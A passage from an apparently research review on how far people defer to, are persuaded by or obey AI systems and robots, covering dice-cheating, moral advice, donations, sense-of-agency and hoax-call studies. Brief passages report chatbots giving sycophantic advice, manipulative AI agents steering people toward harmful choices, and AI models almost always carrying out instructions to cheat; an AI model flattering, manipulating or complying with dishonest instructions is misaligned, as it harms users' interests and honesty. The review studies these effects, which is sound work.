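Some robot studies, by contrast, found that people followed humanlike machines more often than plainer ones. In the Merced evacuation study, the humanlike guide that gestured a lot led more people into danger than the plainer machines did. In the online drone experiment, people reversed their answers 67.9 per cent of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1 per cent when a box-like machine displayed its disagreement as text. But they did so 68.9 per cent of the time with a third machine, which talked like the humanlike robot but looked nothing like a person. The small difference between the first two is therefore probably due more to conversation than to a human shape.

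Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people judge whether a machine's characteristics suit the task, which would explain much of the conflict. People may associate a machine-like voice with a database, which is useful for trivia, while a guide that turns and points is useful to someone looking for a way out. The studies also measured human likeness differently. The trivia experiment used participants' own impressions of the AI, and people who saw it as humanlike may have differed in other ways from those who did not. Researchers could test the explanation by having the same humanlike and machine-like robots answer trivia questions and guide people out of a building.

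### From a changed estimate to an order

People who revise an estimate on a machine's advice are usually trying to be right, which is their own aim, whereas an order may require them to do something that serves none of their aims. The weight people give to a machine's advice therefore cannot show whether they would rename files for 80 minutes or give a stranger electric shocks because a machine told them to.

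It is also hard to tell from the scores whether people were given an order or advice. In the experiments by Lanz and colleagues, both AI and human supervisors shifted people's judgements roughly as far as ordinary advice does. An order from a boss who controlled their promotion may have had no more effect on participants than a suggestion, or their moral objections may have cancelled out the boss's authority.

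Researchers could tell deference from persuasion by asking participants for two answers after the machine gives its estimate. Participants would give one privately, with a bonus for accuracy, and submit the other to the machine. If the submitted answers were consistently closer to the machine's estimate than the private ones, people would be going along with something they did not believe.

A machine can also influence harmful actions without giving orders. In the drone simulation, when the machine disagreed with participants, they went against their first judgement in deciding whether to fire 61.9 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online. The laboratory robot stressed that the decision was theirs and offered only an opinion about what the image showed. No lives were at stake in the simulation, so the rate might be very different with a real missile. But a person who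 would refuse an order to kill civilians could still fire at them if a machine convinced her that they were enemy soldiers.

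## Experiments on acting on a chatbot's advice

Changing an estimate on a screen commits a person to very little. *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which people could lie for money to test whether an AI's advice would also change what they did.

### Cheating at dice

Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. A one was worth 50 pence, a two £1, and so on up to £3 for a six. Most of the 1,817 participants first read a short text that encouraged them either to report honestly or to claim a high number. Volunteers had written half of these texts, and GPT-J, a language model the researchers had trained on the volunteers' writing, had generated the rest.

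Nobody else saw the rolls, so the researchers could not tell whether any one person had lied. They could estimate how much a group lied, because honest reports of a fair die average 3.5 and are sixes one time in six. The table shows the results for people who got no advice and for people who knew only that their advice was equally likely to come from a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
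|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Honest, from the AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Dishonest, from the AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

If everyone who rolled a six reported it, the share of the remaining participants who falsely claimed one is

(share reporting a six − 1/6) ÷ (5/6)

This comes to 5 per cent without advice and 19 per cent after dishonest advice from the AI. With about 200 people in each group, the true increase could be between about 4 and 24 percentage points. These figures exclude smaller lies, such as reporting a four after rolling a two.

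Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference. After dishonest advice, their reports averaged 4.61 when they knew the source and 4.59 when they did not, so a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves would not have helped here. When people guessed the source, 401 of 803 were correct, about the number expected by chance.

The honest advice is the most informative part of the experiment. People who got no advice already lied a little, so participants who simply deferred to the adviser should have lied less after reading an appeal to honesty. Neither human nor AI appeals reduced lying. The dishonest advice therefore seems to have served more as an excuse to lie than as an instruction. People who had read it rated inflating a roll as more justifiable than people who had read honest advice did (41 against 28 on a 100-point scale), but they gave these ratings after reporting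 their rolls and may have been defending what they had just done.

The lies were also small. The researchers paid only one participant in ten for the die roll, so turning a one into a six was worth 25 pence on average, and the loser was a research budget. Leib and colleagues cite evidence that people who cheat at this game are also more likely to dodge fares and skip work, so it does measure something real. But it measures a temptation people already feel. (Getting a machine to do the lying on one's behalf raises separate questions about responsibility.)

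### Moral advice

Research on moral advice from chatbots began almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave 1,851 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). In both versions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Someone can save them in one version by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a large stranger in front of it. ChatGPT had given the researchers contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one life for five, and each participant read one of these answers before judging the dilemma.

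People's judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read. In the version with the stranger, the advice reversed the majority view. The effect was almost the same whether the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Eighty per cent of participants said they would have judged the same way without advice, but even the judgements they said they would have made varied with the advice they had seen.

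The analysis included only the 767 people who correctly remembered who had advised them and what the advice was. People who skimmed the advice were probably influenced less by it, so the effect on ordinary readers is likely to be smaller. Participants also judged an imaginary trolley dilemma, and such judgements may have little to do with how people act.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied advice on more ordinary conflicts between self-interest and helping others. Participants trusted a human philosopher more than an AI, but the same advice influenced them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or the AI. In a second experiment, an AI that had just given inappropriate, rambling advice was as persuasive as one that had advised well, much as people at Georgia Tech still followed a robot to an exit after it had got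 lost. In a third, advice with good reasons worked no better than advice with none, while absurd reasons seemed to make advice less persuasive.

The researchers conclude that people defer to the AI one answer at a time. Their evidence for this is mixed. They reasoned that people who defer should give more weight to advice from an adviser they trust, but participants did not. They also expected advice to work just as well without reasons if people were deferring, and it did. This may not show deference, though, because the reasons for something like picking up litter are obvious. Participants could have supplied them once a recommendation had reminded them of the considerate option.

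Other studies also found that people distrust an AI's moral advice but follow it anyway. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes work in which people were especially wary of utilitarian advice, which aims for the best total outcome even if some people suffer. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants trusted human advisers more but tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice.

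### What cadets wrote and what they chose

In the most realistic study of this kind, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets in a military training exercise worked for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Their adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. After the cadets had answered again, the adviser recommended sparing civilians even though more soldiers would die.

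Twenty of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answer after the first recommendation, as did 10 of the 21 with the person. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and about half returned to their original answer.

In their written explanations, though, many cadets denied that the robot had any moral judgement. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another would use it for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with the human adviser were sometimes just as rude, and one called him an idiot, but none questioned whether he could reason morally. Fewer than 8 per cent of explanations in either group said anything like "just following orders".

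The groups were small enough that the true rates for robot and human could differ by 25 percentage points in either direction. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds only because someone asked them again. About a third of the cadets finished more protective of civilians than they had begun, and only one finished less so, even though they had heard a recommendation in each direction. This suggests that they tested the advice against values they already held rather than simply agreeing with whoever spoke last.

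The machines in these experiments influenced people about as much as a philosopher or a colleague of three months did, both of whom have some standing. This complicates the idea, drawn from the experiments with AI supervisors, that a machine can match only a person without any particular standing. Standing may matter more for instructions than for opinions that people can judge for themselves.

### What people say they did

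*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people act on a chatbot's advice in ordinary life, rather than in hypothetical wars. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, largely ran the randomised trial of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main chatbot models. A control group talked to it about hobbies.

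Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised the figure slightly, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The paper's rates by topic are all lower than the overall 75.6 per cent, from 64.8 per cent for careers to 73.0 per cent for health, apparently because they cover different participants.

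Participants often followed the advice even on serious matters. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed it. The rate was also above 60 per cent for actions that an automated rating placed in the top two categories for stakes, meaning they were consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. But participants chose their own problems, and most chose fairly mild ones.

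The advice did not make people noticeably happier. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people who had followed tips about their hobbies. People who are ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better without the advice causing the improvement.

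These results all depend on what people said they had done. If a chatbot tells a man to walk more, speak to his manager and go to bed earlier, and he goes for one walk, he can truthfully say that he followed its advice. He may have been planning the walk anyway, or he may say yes because he thinks the researchers want him to. Nearly six in ten people in the hobby group also reported following advice, which shows how easily people say yes, although the chatbot had offered them suggestions too.

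So the 75.6 per cent figure is not the share of people whose behaviour the chatbot changed. The 16-point gap between the groups doesn't cleanly measure the chatbot's effect either, because the hobby chatbot also gave advice, though less of it and about different things. Estimating that effect would require a group that got no advice, and records of behaviour such as appointments or step counts.

Flattery may also inflate the figure, since advice to do what one already meant to do is easy to follow. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which chatbots gave more sycophantic advice than people did, and an exploratory analysis by Luettgau and colleagues linked flattery to higher rates of following advice.

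The trial provides no evidence on harmful advice, because the researchers' filter caught the potentially harmful messages, 0.09 per cent of the total, before anyone read them.

### Money and signatures

Donations let researchers observe what people do instead of asking them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had 2,888 people hold a text conversation and then decide how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour and came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. A control group had an unrelated chat with an AI.

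The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be as low as 1.5 pence or as high as 11.6. The 14.7-pence gap between them is estimated more precisely, with a 95 per cent interval of 11.3 to 18.1. Much of the gap came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. The canvassers were typing to strangers and might have done better in person.

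Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The experiment therefore shows that an AI can be very persuasive, but not that people defer to it because it is a machine. In the same paper's experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been practising against it.

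The effect on giving was no longer detectable about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave participants another £1 to divide.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of action, including whether people signed real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, after a chatbot urged them to. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

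Changing people's opinions and getting them to act seem to require different methods. Chatbots told to supply facts about the issue were among the best at increasing support for a petition but the worst at getting signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few versions, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about −0.48 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the chatbot mainly got people to act on a view they already held.

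### Persuasion and obedience

Persuasion changes what people want or believe, and they then act of their own accord. Obedience doesn't require that change, so a participant in Milgram's experiments could want to stop at every switch and still press the next one. One way to tell the two apart is to remove whoever is asking, because a persuaded person should carry on, at least for a while, and an obedient one should stop. Most of Milgram's participants, for example, would not raise the voltage far unless somebody told them to.

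By this test, the donations to Save the Children were mostly a result of persuasion, because people decided how much to give after the conversation had ended, when nobody could insist. Some social pressure may have carried over. Donors rated the AI well above the canvassers for drawing them into commitments step by step, which can work on people who have not really changed their minds. But they also rated it higher on every other technique, so the ratings may only reflect that the conversation had convinced them.

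The dice players fit neither category well. They already wanted the money, and the advice made it easier to take. They could follow the advice without accepting that the adviser had a right to give orders. Advice to be honest failed, which suggests that they did not accept such a right.

Robots in Manitoba and in Haring's studies got less obedience than human experimenters did when pressing people who wanted to stop to continue. Chatbots have been at least as effective as humans when they offered an argument or an excuse. Both findings can be true if machines are weak at giving orders but good at giving reasons, though the Polish robot that ordered shocks may be an exception.

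### How cost and harm affect the results

The acts in these experiments range from profitable to mildly expensive.

| What people did | Cost to them | Harm to others | Result with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated a die roll (Leib and colleagues) | None; they stood to gain | Small loss to the researchers | Average report of 4.59, against 3.98 without advice |
| Signed a petition (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Personal details and future emails | None | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signed |
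| Clicked a screen up to 100 times for charity (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Tedium | None | 2.3 more clicks |
| Gave away part of a bonus (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Up to £1 | None | 21.3 pence more |
| Followed personal advice, by their own account (Luettgau and colleagues) | Varied | Not measured | 75.6%, against 59.5% after a chat about hobbies |
| Divided deaths in an imaginary war (Tossell and colleagues) | None | Imaginary | 49% changed their answer |

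The chatbots' influence does not fall steadily as actions require more money or effort, but the range tested is too narrow to reveal much. The clicking task, which took the most effort, hints at a limit. Its effect was the weakest and was no longer significant when the researchers left out one petition about child poverty. The cause and the chatbot's approach may matter as much as the money or effort required. In the petition experiments, the chatbots raised donations by only about 8 pence, far less than the AI that appealed for Save the Children.

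There is much less evidence on harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 233 people in which manipulative AI agents shifted choices towards harmful financial and emotional options. The scenarios were hypothetical, and any harm would have fallen on the participants themselves. None of these experiments had a chatbot persuade someone to actually hurt another person. Clinical and criminal cases involve far worse outcomes, but they cannot show how often people refuse.

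The experiments also never had a chatbot ask users to give up a serious amount of money or time. The coins task comes closest to testing a pointless sacrifice, but little money was at stake. Repeated contact wasn't tested either. Luettgau and colleagues studied a single conversation, whereas some people talk to the same chatbot every day for months.

A small change to the dice game would test obedience more directly. A chatbot could tell players to report a one whatever they rolled. Obeying would cost them up to £2.50, so the instruction wouldn't give them an excuse to do something they already wanted to do. One group would get an argument for reporting a one and another only the instruction, so researchers could compare persuasion with obedience. To study harm, researchers could have the chatbot advise players to report a six, as before, but take the extra money from another participant's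 earnings.

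## Responsibility and sense of agency under a machine's orders

The dice players who lied after reading dishonest advice seem to have used it as an excuse. An order could be a better excuse, because the person who carries it out can feel that somebody else made the decision. This loss of responsibility is the core of Milgram's agentic state. If machines can cause it too, people might do harmful things for them without feeling responsible. This worry assumes that a machine's orders make people feel less responsible and that people who feel less responsible obey more. There is some evidence for the first claim but very little for the second.

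### Ratings and milliseconds

The simplest way to measure how responsible people felt is to ask them, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. But someone who has just hurt a stranger has an obvious motive to say that she was only following orders. Researchers therefore also try to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, without asking about it. They use intentional binding, an effect in which the interval between an act and its result feels shorter when people cause the result on purpose than when their body moves involuntarily.

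In a typical trial, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the delay in milliseconds. In a comparison condition, the experimenter pushes her finger down on the key. Then

binding = estimate when the experimenter moves the finger − estimate when the participant presses the key

Suppose the tone comes after 500 milliseconds. The participant guesses 440 when the experimenter pushes her finger down and 370 when she decides to press, so the binding is 70 milliseconds. If she guesses 430 when she presses on command, the binding is only 10 milliseconds. Researchers would take this to mean she had lost most of her sense of agency.

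Some psychologists dispute that reading, arguing that any cause and its effect seem closer together in time and that intention accounts for only part of the shortening. On this view, a longer estimate may just mean that the participant connected the key press with the tone less strongly, perhaps because she was paying attention to the person giving orders. The measure has the advantage that hardly anyone knows which answer would make them look innocent, but a guess about a fraction of a second is very different from what most people mean by feeling responsible.

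### Real shocks, given freely or on order

In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) applied both measures to orders to harm someone. In the first experiment, 60 female students worked in pairs and took turns as agent and victim. On each trial, the agent could press one key to harm the victim and earn 5 pence, or another to leave her alone. For some pairs the harm was a loss of 5 pence, and for others it was a real, mildly painful electric shock to the hand. The agent first made 60 free choices while the experimenter looked elsewhere. The experimenter then stood next to her and told her which key to press each time.

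The tone followed after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, averaging 500 milliseconds. Agents estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds on average when they chose freely and 437 when they obeyed. Their estimates under orders did not differ reliably from those they gave when the experimenter pushed their finger down. The effect was similar whether or not a particular key press harmed the victim. This suggests that taking orders, rather than guilt about what the orders required, reduced the sense of agency.

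A second experiment with 20 women, all using shocks, found a similar gap (366 against 425 milliseconds). The women rated their responsibility at 87 per cent when they chose freely and 35 per cent when they obeyed. Their brains' early response to the tone was weaker under orders, even though the tone was identical.

In the first experiment, free choice always came before orders, so the estimates might have drifted as the session went on. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, varied the sequence and still found the effect. They also replaced the experimenter with a third volunteer, who stood beside the agent and decided what to order. Agents' estimates rose from 437 milliseconds under free choice to 487 under orders, and their felt responsibility fell from 89 to 41 per cent. All three volunteers swapped roles during the session, so people can feel less responsible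 without thinking that whoever commands them has any special authority. This matters for machines, because people may not grant them any authority either.

Another experiment in the same paper came close to testing orders from a machine. The commander pressed a key, and the agent's screen showed an instruction either to deliver a shock or to withhold it. In one condition, the instruction matched the commander's choice. In another, the link between her key press and the instruction was random, and the agents knew this. They rated their responsibility at 37 per cent when the commander chose the instruction and 36 per cent when it was random. When they were free to ignore the instruction, the rating was 83 per cent.

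So an instruction that nobody had really chosen relieved people of responsibility about as much as one from a person. The analysis included only 31 participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The researchers had also told agents to follow whatever appeared on the screen, so participants may have been shifting responsibility to the people running the study, as they may have with the robot experimenters.

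### Instructions from a robot

*When robots tell you what to do* (Barlas, 2019) directly compared instructions from a person and a robot. Barlas described the procedure in a later talk, *Sense of Agency in Individual and Joint Actions* (2022). In the first experiment, 60 people pressed a left or right key, which produced a tone. In separate blocks of 80 trials, they chose the key themselves, obeyed a person who said "Left!" or "Right!", or obeyed a Nao, the small humanoid robot used in Manitoba. Half the participants were told that the robot made its own decisions by modelling how humans choose, and the other half that its instructions were pre-programmed.

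People showed less binding and felt less in control when they followed instructions than when they chose for themselves. Whether a person or the robot gave the instructions made no reliable difference, nor did hearing that the robot decided for itself. A second experiment, in which 48 people pressed keys that changed the expression on a face, had the same result. An experiment in which 60 people try every condition has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations (2.8 ÷ √60), so these experiments could have missed a smaller difference between the robot and the person.

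The more serious limitation is that participants only pressed a left or right key, which gave them no reason to refuse and nothing to feel guilty about afterwards. Barlas provides the best evidence that a robot's instructions can reduce the sense of agency as much as a person's, but the evidence covers only harmless acts.

People who thought the robot looked more human felt more in control when they followed its instructions. This is unexpected if machines make people feel less responsible through diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible when someone else shares in an act or decision. People should find it easier to share responsibility with a humanlike robot than with one that seems like an appliance.

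Experiments in which people work alongside a machine conflict on whether attributing intentions to it reduces their own sense of agency. *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) reported that it does, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. But in *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, a study of 28 people, participants' sense of agency fell sharply when their partner was a simple motor, to which few people would attribute intentions. The machines did not tell people what to do in either study.

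*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) brings the research closer to real harm by studying military decisions. According to the preprint, cadets played drone operators and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. They reported feeling less responsible when they interacted with either of two AIs, but binding, the implicit measure, showed a greater sense of agency in morally difficult situations. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one concerns the presence of an AI and the other the type of decision. Still, they are a reason not to treat binding and felt responsibility as the same thing. The cadets made the final decision themselves, so the study measures an AI's influence more than obedience to it.

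Wolff, in a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, also studied influence without orders. Advice from an AI and from a person had comparable effects across nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. Advice to respect moral rules changed people's choices, while utilitarian advice had little effect. A second study extended the comparison to 20 everyday dilemmas, where both selfish and altruistic advice had an effect. Like Barlas's results, these suggest that it matters little whether guidance comes from a person or a machine, though a changed judgement does not show that someone feels less responsible for it.

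### When a person commands the machine

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) tested people giving orders to a machine, so it does not show how people respond to a machine's commands. Participants decided whether a victim would get a mild shock and passed the order to either a person or a mechanical device that pressed the button. In a third condition, they relayed the experimenter's orders to a person.

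The table shows how responsible participants felt in this and the earlier experiments.

| What the participant did | Felt responsibility | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Chose freely whether to give a shock | 87% | Caspar and colleagues, 2016 |
| Gave shocks on the experimenter's orders | 35% | Caspar and colleagues, 2016 |
| Had a finger pushed down by the experimenter, with no shock | 18% | Caspar and colleagues, 2016 |
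| Gave shocks on another volunteer's orders | 41% | Caspar and colleagues, 2018 |
| Followed a random instruction on a screen | 36% | Caspar and colleagues, 2018 |
| Relayed the experimenter's orders to a person | 56% | Caspar and colleagues, 2022 |
| Commanded a person | 76% | Caspar and colleagues, 2022 |
| Commanded a robot | 86% | Caspar and colleagues, 2022 |

The 2022 figures come from the second of two studies, which had 48 participants. In the first, which had 40, people felt about equally responsible whether they commanded a robot (82 per cent) or a person (81 per cent). The ten-point gap in the second study is therefore only weak evidence that people share responsibility with a human subordinate but not with a machine.

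Across the two studies, 20 of 88 participants refused to pass on at least some orders to give a shock. Almost nobody refused in Milgram's version with a similar division of labour, but Caspar's participants could disobey just by pressing the other button, without having to argue with anyone.

Estimates of the delay did not differ between commanding a robot, commanding a person and relaying orders, although the responsibility ratings did. Only 28 people provided usable estimates, so small differences remain possible. In the 2018 study, too, commanders said they felt highly responsible, but their estimates were no shorter when they gave orders than when they watched. Caspar and colleagues suggest that commanders may have reported responsibility because they knew they ought to feel it. Binding may also depend partly on physically performing an action, which would make it a poor measure of responsibility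 for giving orders.

### Getting an AI to cheat

People can also use a machine to avoid the moral discomfort of doing something dishonest themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which Americans reported ten die rolls and earned up to 6 cents for each. When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. When a machine reported for them, about 75 per cent were honest if they had to specify what it should report for each number, about half if they chose example data to train it, and only about 15 per cent if they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

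Anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as partly dishonest, so the 15 per cent figure is based on a strict definition of honesty. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported numbers instead. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who delegated were about as dishonest as in the first.

The machine itself does not seem to have made people cheat. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no reliable evidence that people asked for more from the machine. The dial probably made cheating feel less wrong because people could seek a profit without stating the lie. However, Rahwan (2025) reported in *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* that, after delegating, many participants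 wanted to do the tasks themselves.

In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who involved an AI in deciding how much money to give a recipient gave less. People who attributed more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it. The study links responsibility to behaviour in the same people, but the behaviour was delegating a decision to a machine rather than obeying one.

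These experiments do not show that people will readily cheat when a machine orders them to, because someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to say what the lie is or tell it herself. A person who is explicitly ordered to cheat knows exactly what that involves and has to do it. She can blame whoever gave the order, but that may not be enough to overcome her reluctance.

Köbis and colleagues also asked 975 people to carry out the written instructions. About half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused, even though the researchers paid people to comply. The AI models nearly always did as instructed. Humans wrote all the instructions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have been more willing to cheat for a machine. It does show that making dishonesty easier to request does not necessarily make it easier to carry out. A closer parallel to the dial would be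 an order so vague that the recipient did not have to think about what she was doing.

### Does feeling less responsible make people obey?

The essay *Rethinking personhood and agency* suggests that people who feel less responsible are often more willing to tolerate harm. It warns that people may follow AI recommendations uncritically because they see the system as the one making the decision. This sounds plausible, but most of the experiments on agency cannot test it because participants nearly always obeyed, leaving too few refusals to compare with their ratings. The 2016 paper suggested a connection between reduced agency and compliance but did not test it.

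Caspar's *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* is the only study here that links felt responsibility with refusal in the same people. Its main experiment used 180 volunteers and several changes designed to make disobedience more common. The experimenter stayed in another room, and volunteers heard orders to give or withhold a shock through headphones. Of the 180, 108 said they had deliberately disobeyed at least once. Those who felt more responsible tended to refuse more of the orders to give a shock, with a correlation of 0.30.

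With a sample of this size, the true correlation is probably between about 0.16 and 0.43. The square of the observed correlation is 0.09, so differences in felt responsibility account for about 9 per cent of the variation in refusal. Refusing could also have made participants feel more responsible, rather than the reverse. They rated their responsibility after the task, and those who had refused dozens of orders had been making their own decisions.

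The effects of other parts of the experiment are clearer because the researcher assigned them at random. People refused 43 per cent of the orders to give a shock when they heard no reason for the experiment, but only 20 per cent when told that it would help researchers understand brain activity. Paying 5 cents per shock reduced refusals from 45 to 25 per cent. The evidence that a good reason and a little money cause obedience is therefore stronger than the evidence that a loss of responsibility does.

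There is also some evidence against a simple link. In the second of the 2022 studies, participants felt ten points more responsible when they commanded a robot than when they commanded a person. If responsibility restrained them, they should have ordered fewer shocks through the robot, but the averages were nearly the same, at 22.6 out of a possible 60 through the robot and 22.5 through the person. In the 2018 study, differences in people's sense of agency as agents and commanders did not predict differences in how many shocks they chose to give. Neither result rules out a link under orders, because these people were choosing freely.

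Brain scans might eventually explain why some people keep feeling responsible under orders when others do not. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) suggests that processes in the middle of the frontal lobe may help people keep feeling accountable. This leaves open whether people who feel accountable are more likely to refuse.

No published experiment appears to have measured both felt responsibility and obedience in people taking harmful orders from a machine. Caspar's headphone experiment would be easy to adapt because its orders were already recordings, though participants were meant to think they were live. Researchers could tell half the participants that a computer was choosing the orders. They could also ask everyone how responsible they felt after the first few orders, then test whether the answers predicted later refusals. This would avoid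 relying on ratings given after people have already obeyed or refused.

Some results give reason to doubt that responsibility explains the difference between human and machine authority. Barlas found that robots and people reduce the sense of agency equally, so if responsibility were the explanation, they should get similar obedience. But participants in Manitoba were much less likely to finish the task for a robot than for a man, and Lanz and colleagues found that an AI supervisor had less influence over an unethical decision than a human one. People may have felt more responsible in those situations than they did when pressing a left or right key, or they may have felt free to blame the machine and still disliked doing what it told them.

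## Hoax calls and orders from authorities nobody has checked

Telephone orders are a useful comparison for chatbots because a stranger's voice on the telephone, like a chatbot, has no body, and the listener often cannot tell who is behind it. A robot experimenter, by contrast, is in the room and has been introduced by somebody from the university. The comparison is limited because people who take orders by telephone think they are listening to a doctor or a police officer, whereas most people who use a chatbot know that it is a machine. The evidence therefore applies most directly to an AI that poses as a person or claims to act for an institution.

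### When Milgram's experimenter left the room

In one version of Milgram's experiment, the experimenter explained the task, was called away and left a telephone number. Haslam and colleagues checked the original data sheets and found that nine of 40 participants went to 450 volts. When the experimenter stayed in the room and the learner's cries came through the wall, 25 of 40 did. Milgram writes that the absent experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and that only a third as many people obeyed to the end.

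Haslam and colleagues also compared all four versions in which the experimenter was absent with the 17 in which he was present. Obedience was 33 per cent when he was absent and 46 per cent when he was present. In two of the four, a fellow volunteer also took the experimenter's place, but the experimenter's distance was still associated with lower obedience after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

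Some participants seem to have avoided both obeying and refusing. Many of those who took orders by telephone skipped shocks or gave weaker ones than the experimenter had asked for, according to Coggle's study diagram *variations to milgram's experiment*. The diagram is a poor source, since it also gives an obedience rate of 20.5 per cent, which is impossible with 40 people. But the behaviour fits what Milgram saw even when the experimenter was present. Some people pressed the switch as briefly as they could, which he thought was easier for them than open defiance. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, participants could skip or weaken shocks without his noticing.

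Milgram also found that the experimenter could often get a disobedient participant to continue by coming back into the room. He thought people were reluctant to seem rude or hurt the experimenter's feelings, and both are easier to risk at a distance.

A recent Polish experiment tested the effect of distance more cleanly by assigning people to conditions at random. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) describes how Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb put 160 people through the shortened procedure, which ends at 150 volts. With the experimenter in the same room, 69 of 80 participants pressed all ten switches, compared with 59 of 80 when he was in another room. The drop of 12.5 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0 to 25, so the evidence for it is borderline. Milgram's drop was 40 points, but his procedure continued for another 300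 volts, which gave participants more chances to refuse.

Doliński and Grzyb argue that participants are torn between harming the learner and harming the experimenter, who has put time into the study and has just paid them. On this account, people feel less torn when the experimenter is out of sight.

### The doctor nobody had met

A study in a real hospital, published by Charles Hofling and colleagues in 1966, seems to show the opposite. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes it in detail. A researcher calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital, none of whom had met him. He asked each one to find a drug called Astroten in the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

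Hospital rules did not allow nurses to give drugs on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's list of approved medicines. Even so, 21 of the 22 nurses went to give the dose. Only one asked who Dr Smith was and why he was on the ward. The researchers had invented the drug and filled the box with harmless pills, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before she reached the patient. The study therefore could not show how many nurses might have changed their minds at the bedside.

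The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital and asked what they would do. Thirty-one said they would refuse, including all 21 students. These were not the nurses who had taken the call, most were less experienced, and they had no impatient doctor on the line, so the study cannot measure exactly how far nurses misjudge themselves. But the gap between what this group predicted and what the other nurses did is too large to ignore, and it resembles the mistake that Yale students made about Milgram's participants. Knowing the results does not seem to correct this mistake. In an online study of 414 adults by Mazzocco and colleagues in 2025, half the participants learned that 65 per cent of people had obeyed Milgram to the end, but this made no significant difference to how they thought they would behave.

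One reason the absent doctor got so much more obedience than Milgram's absent experimenter is that the nurses had much less to object to. Milgram's participants heard a man cry out and had to decide again at every switch, while the nurses got one request to do something they did every night. In interviews afterwards, about half of the nurses who had complied said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The rest had assumed that a dose a doctor ordered must be safe.

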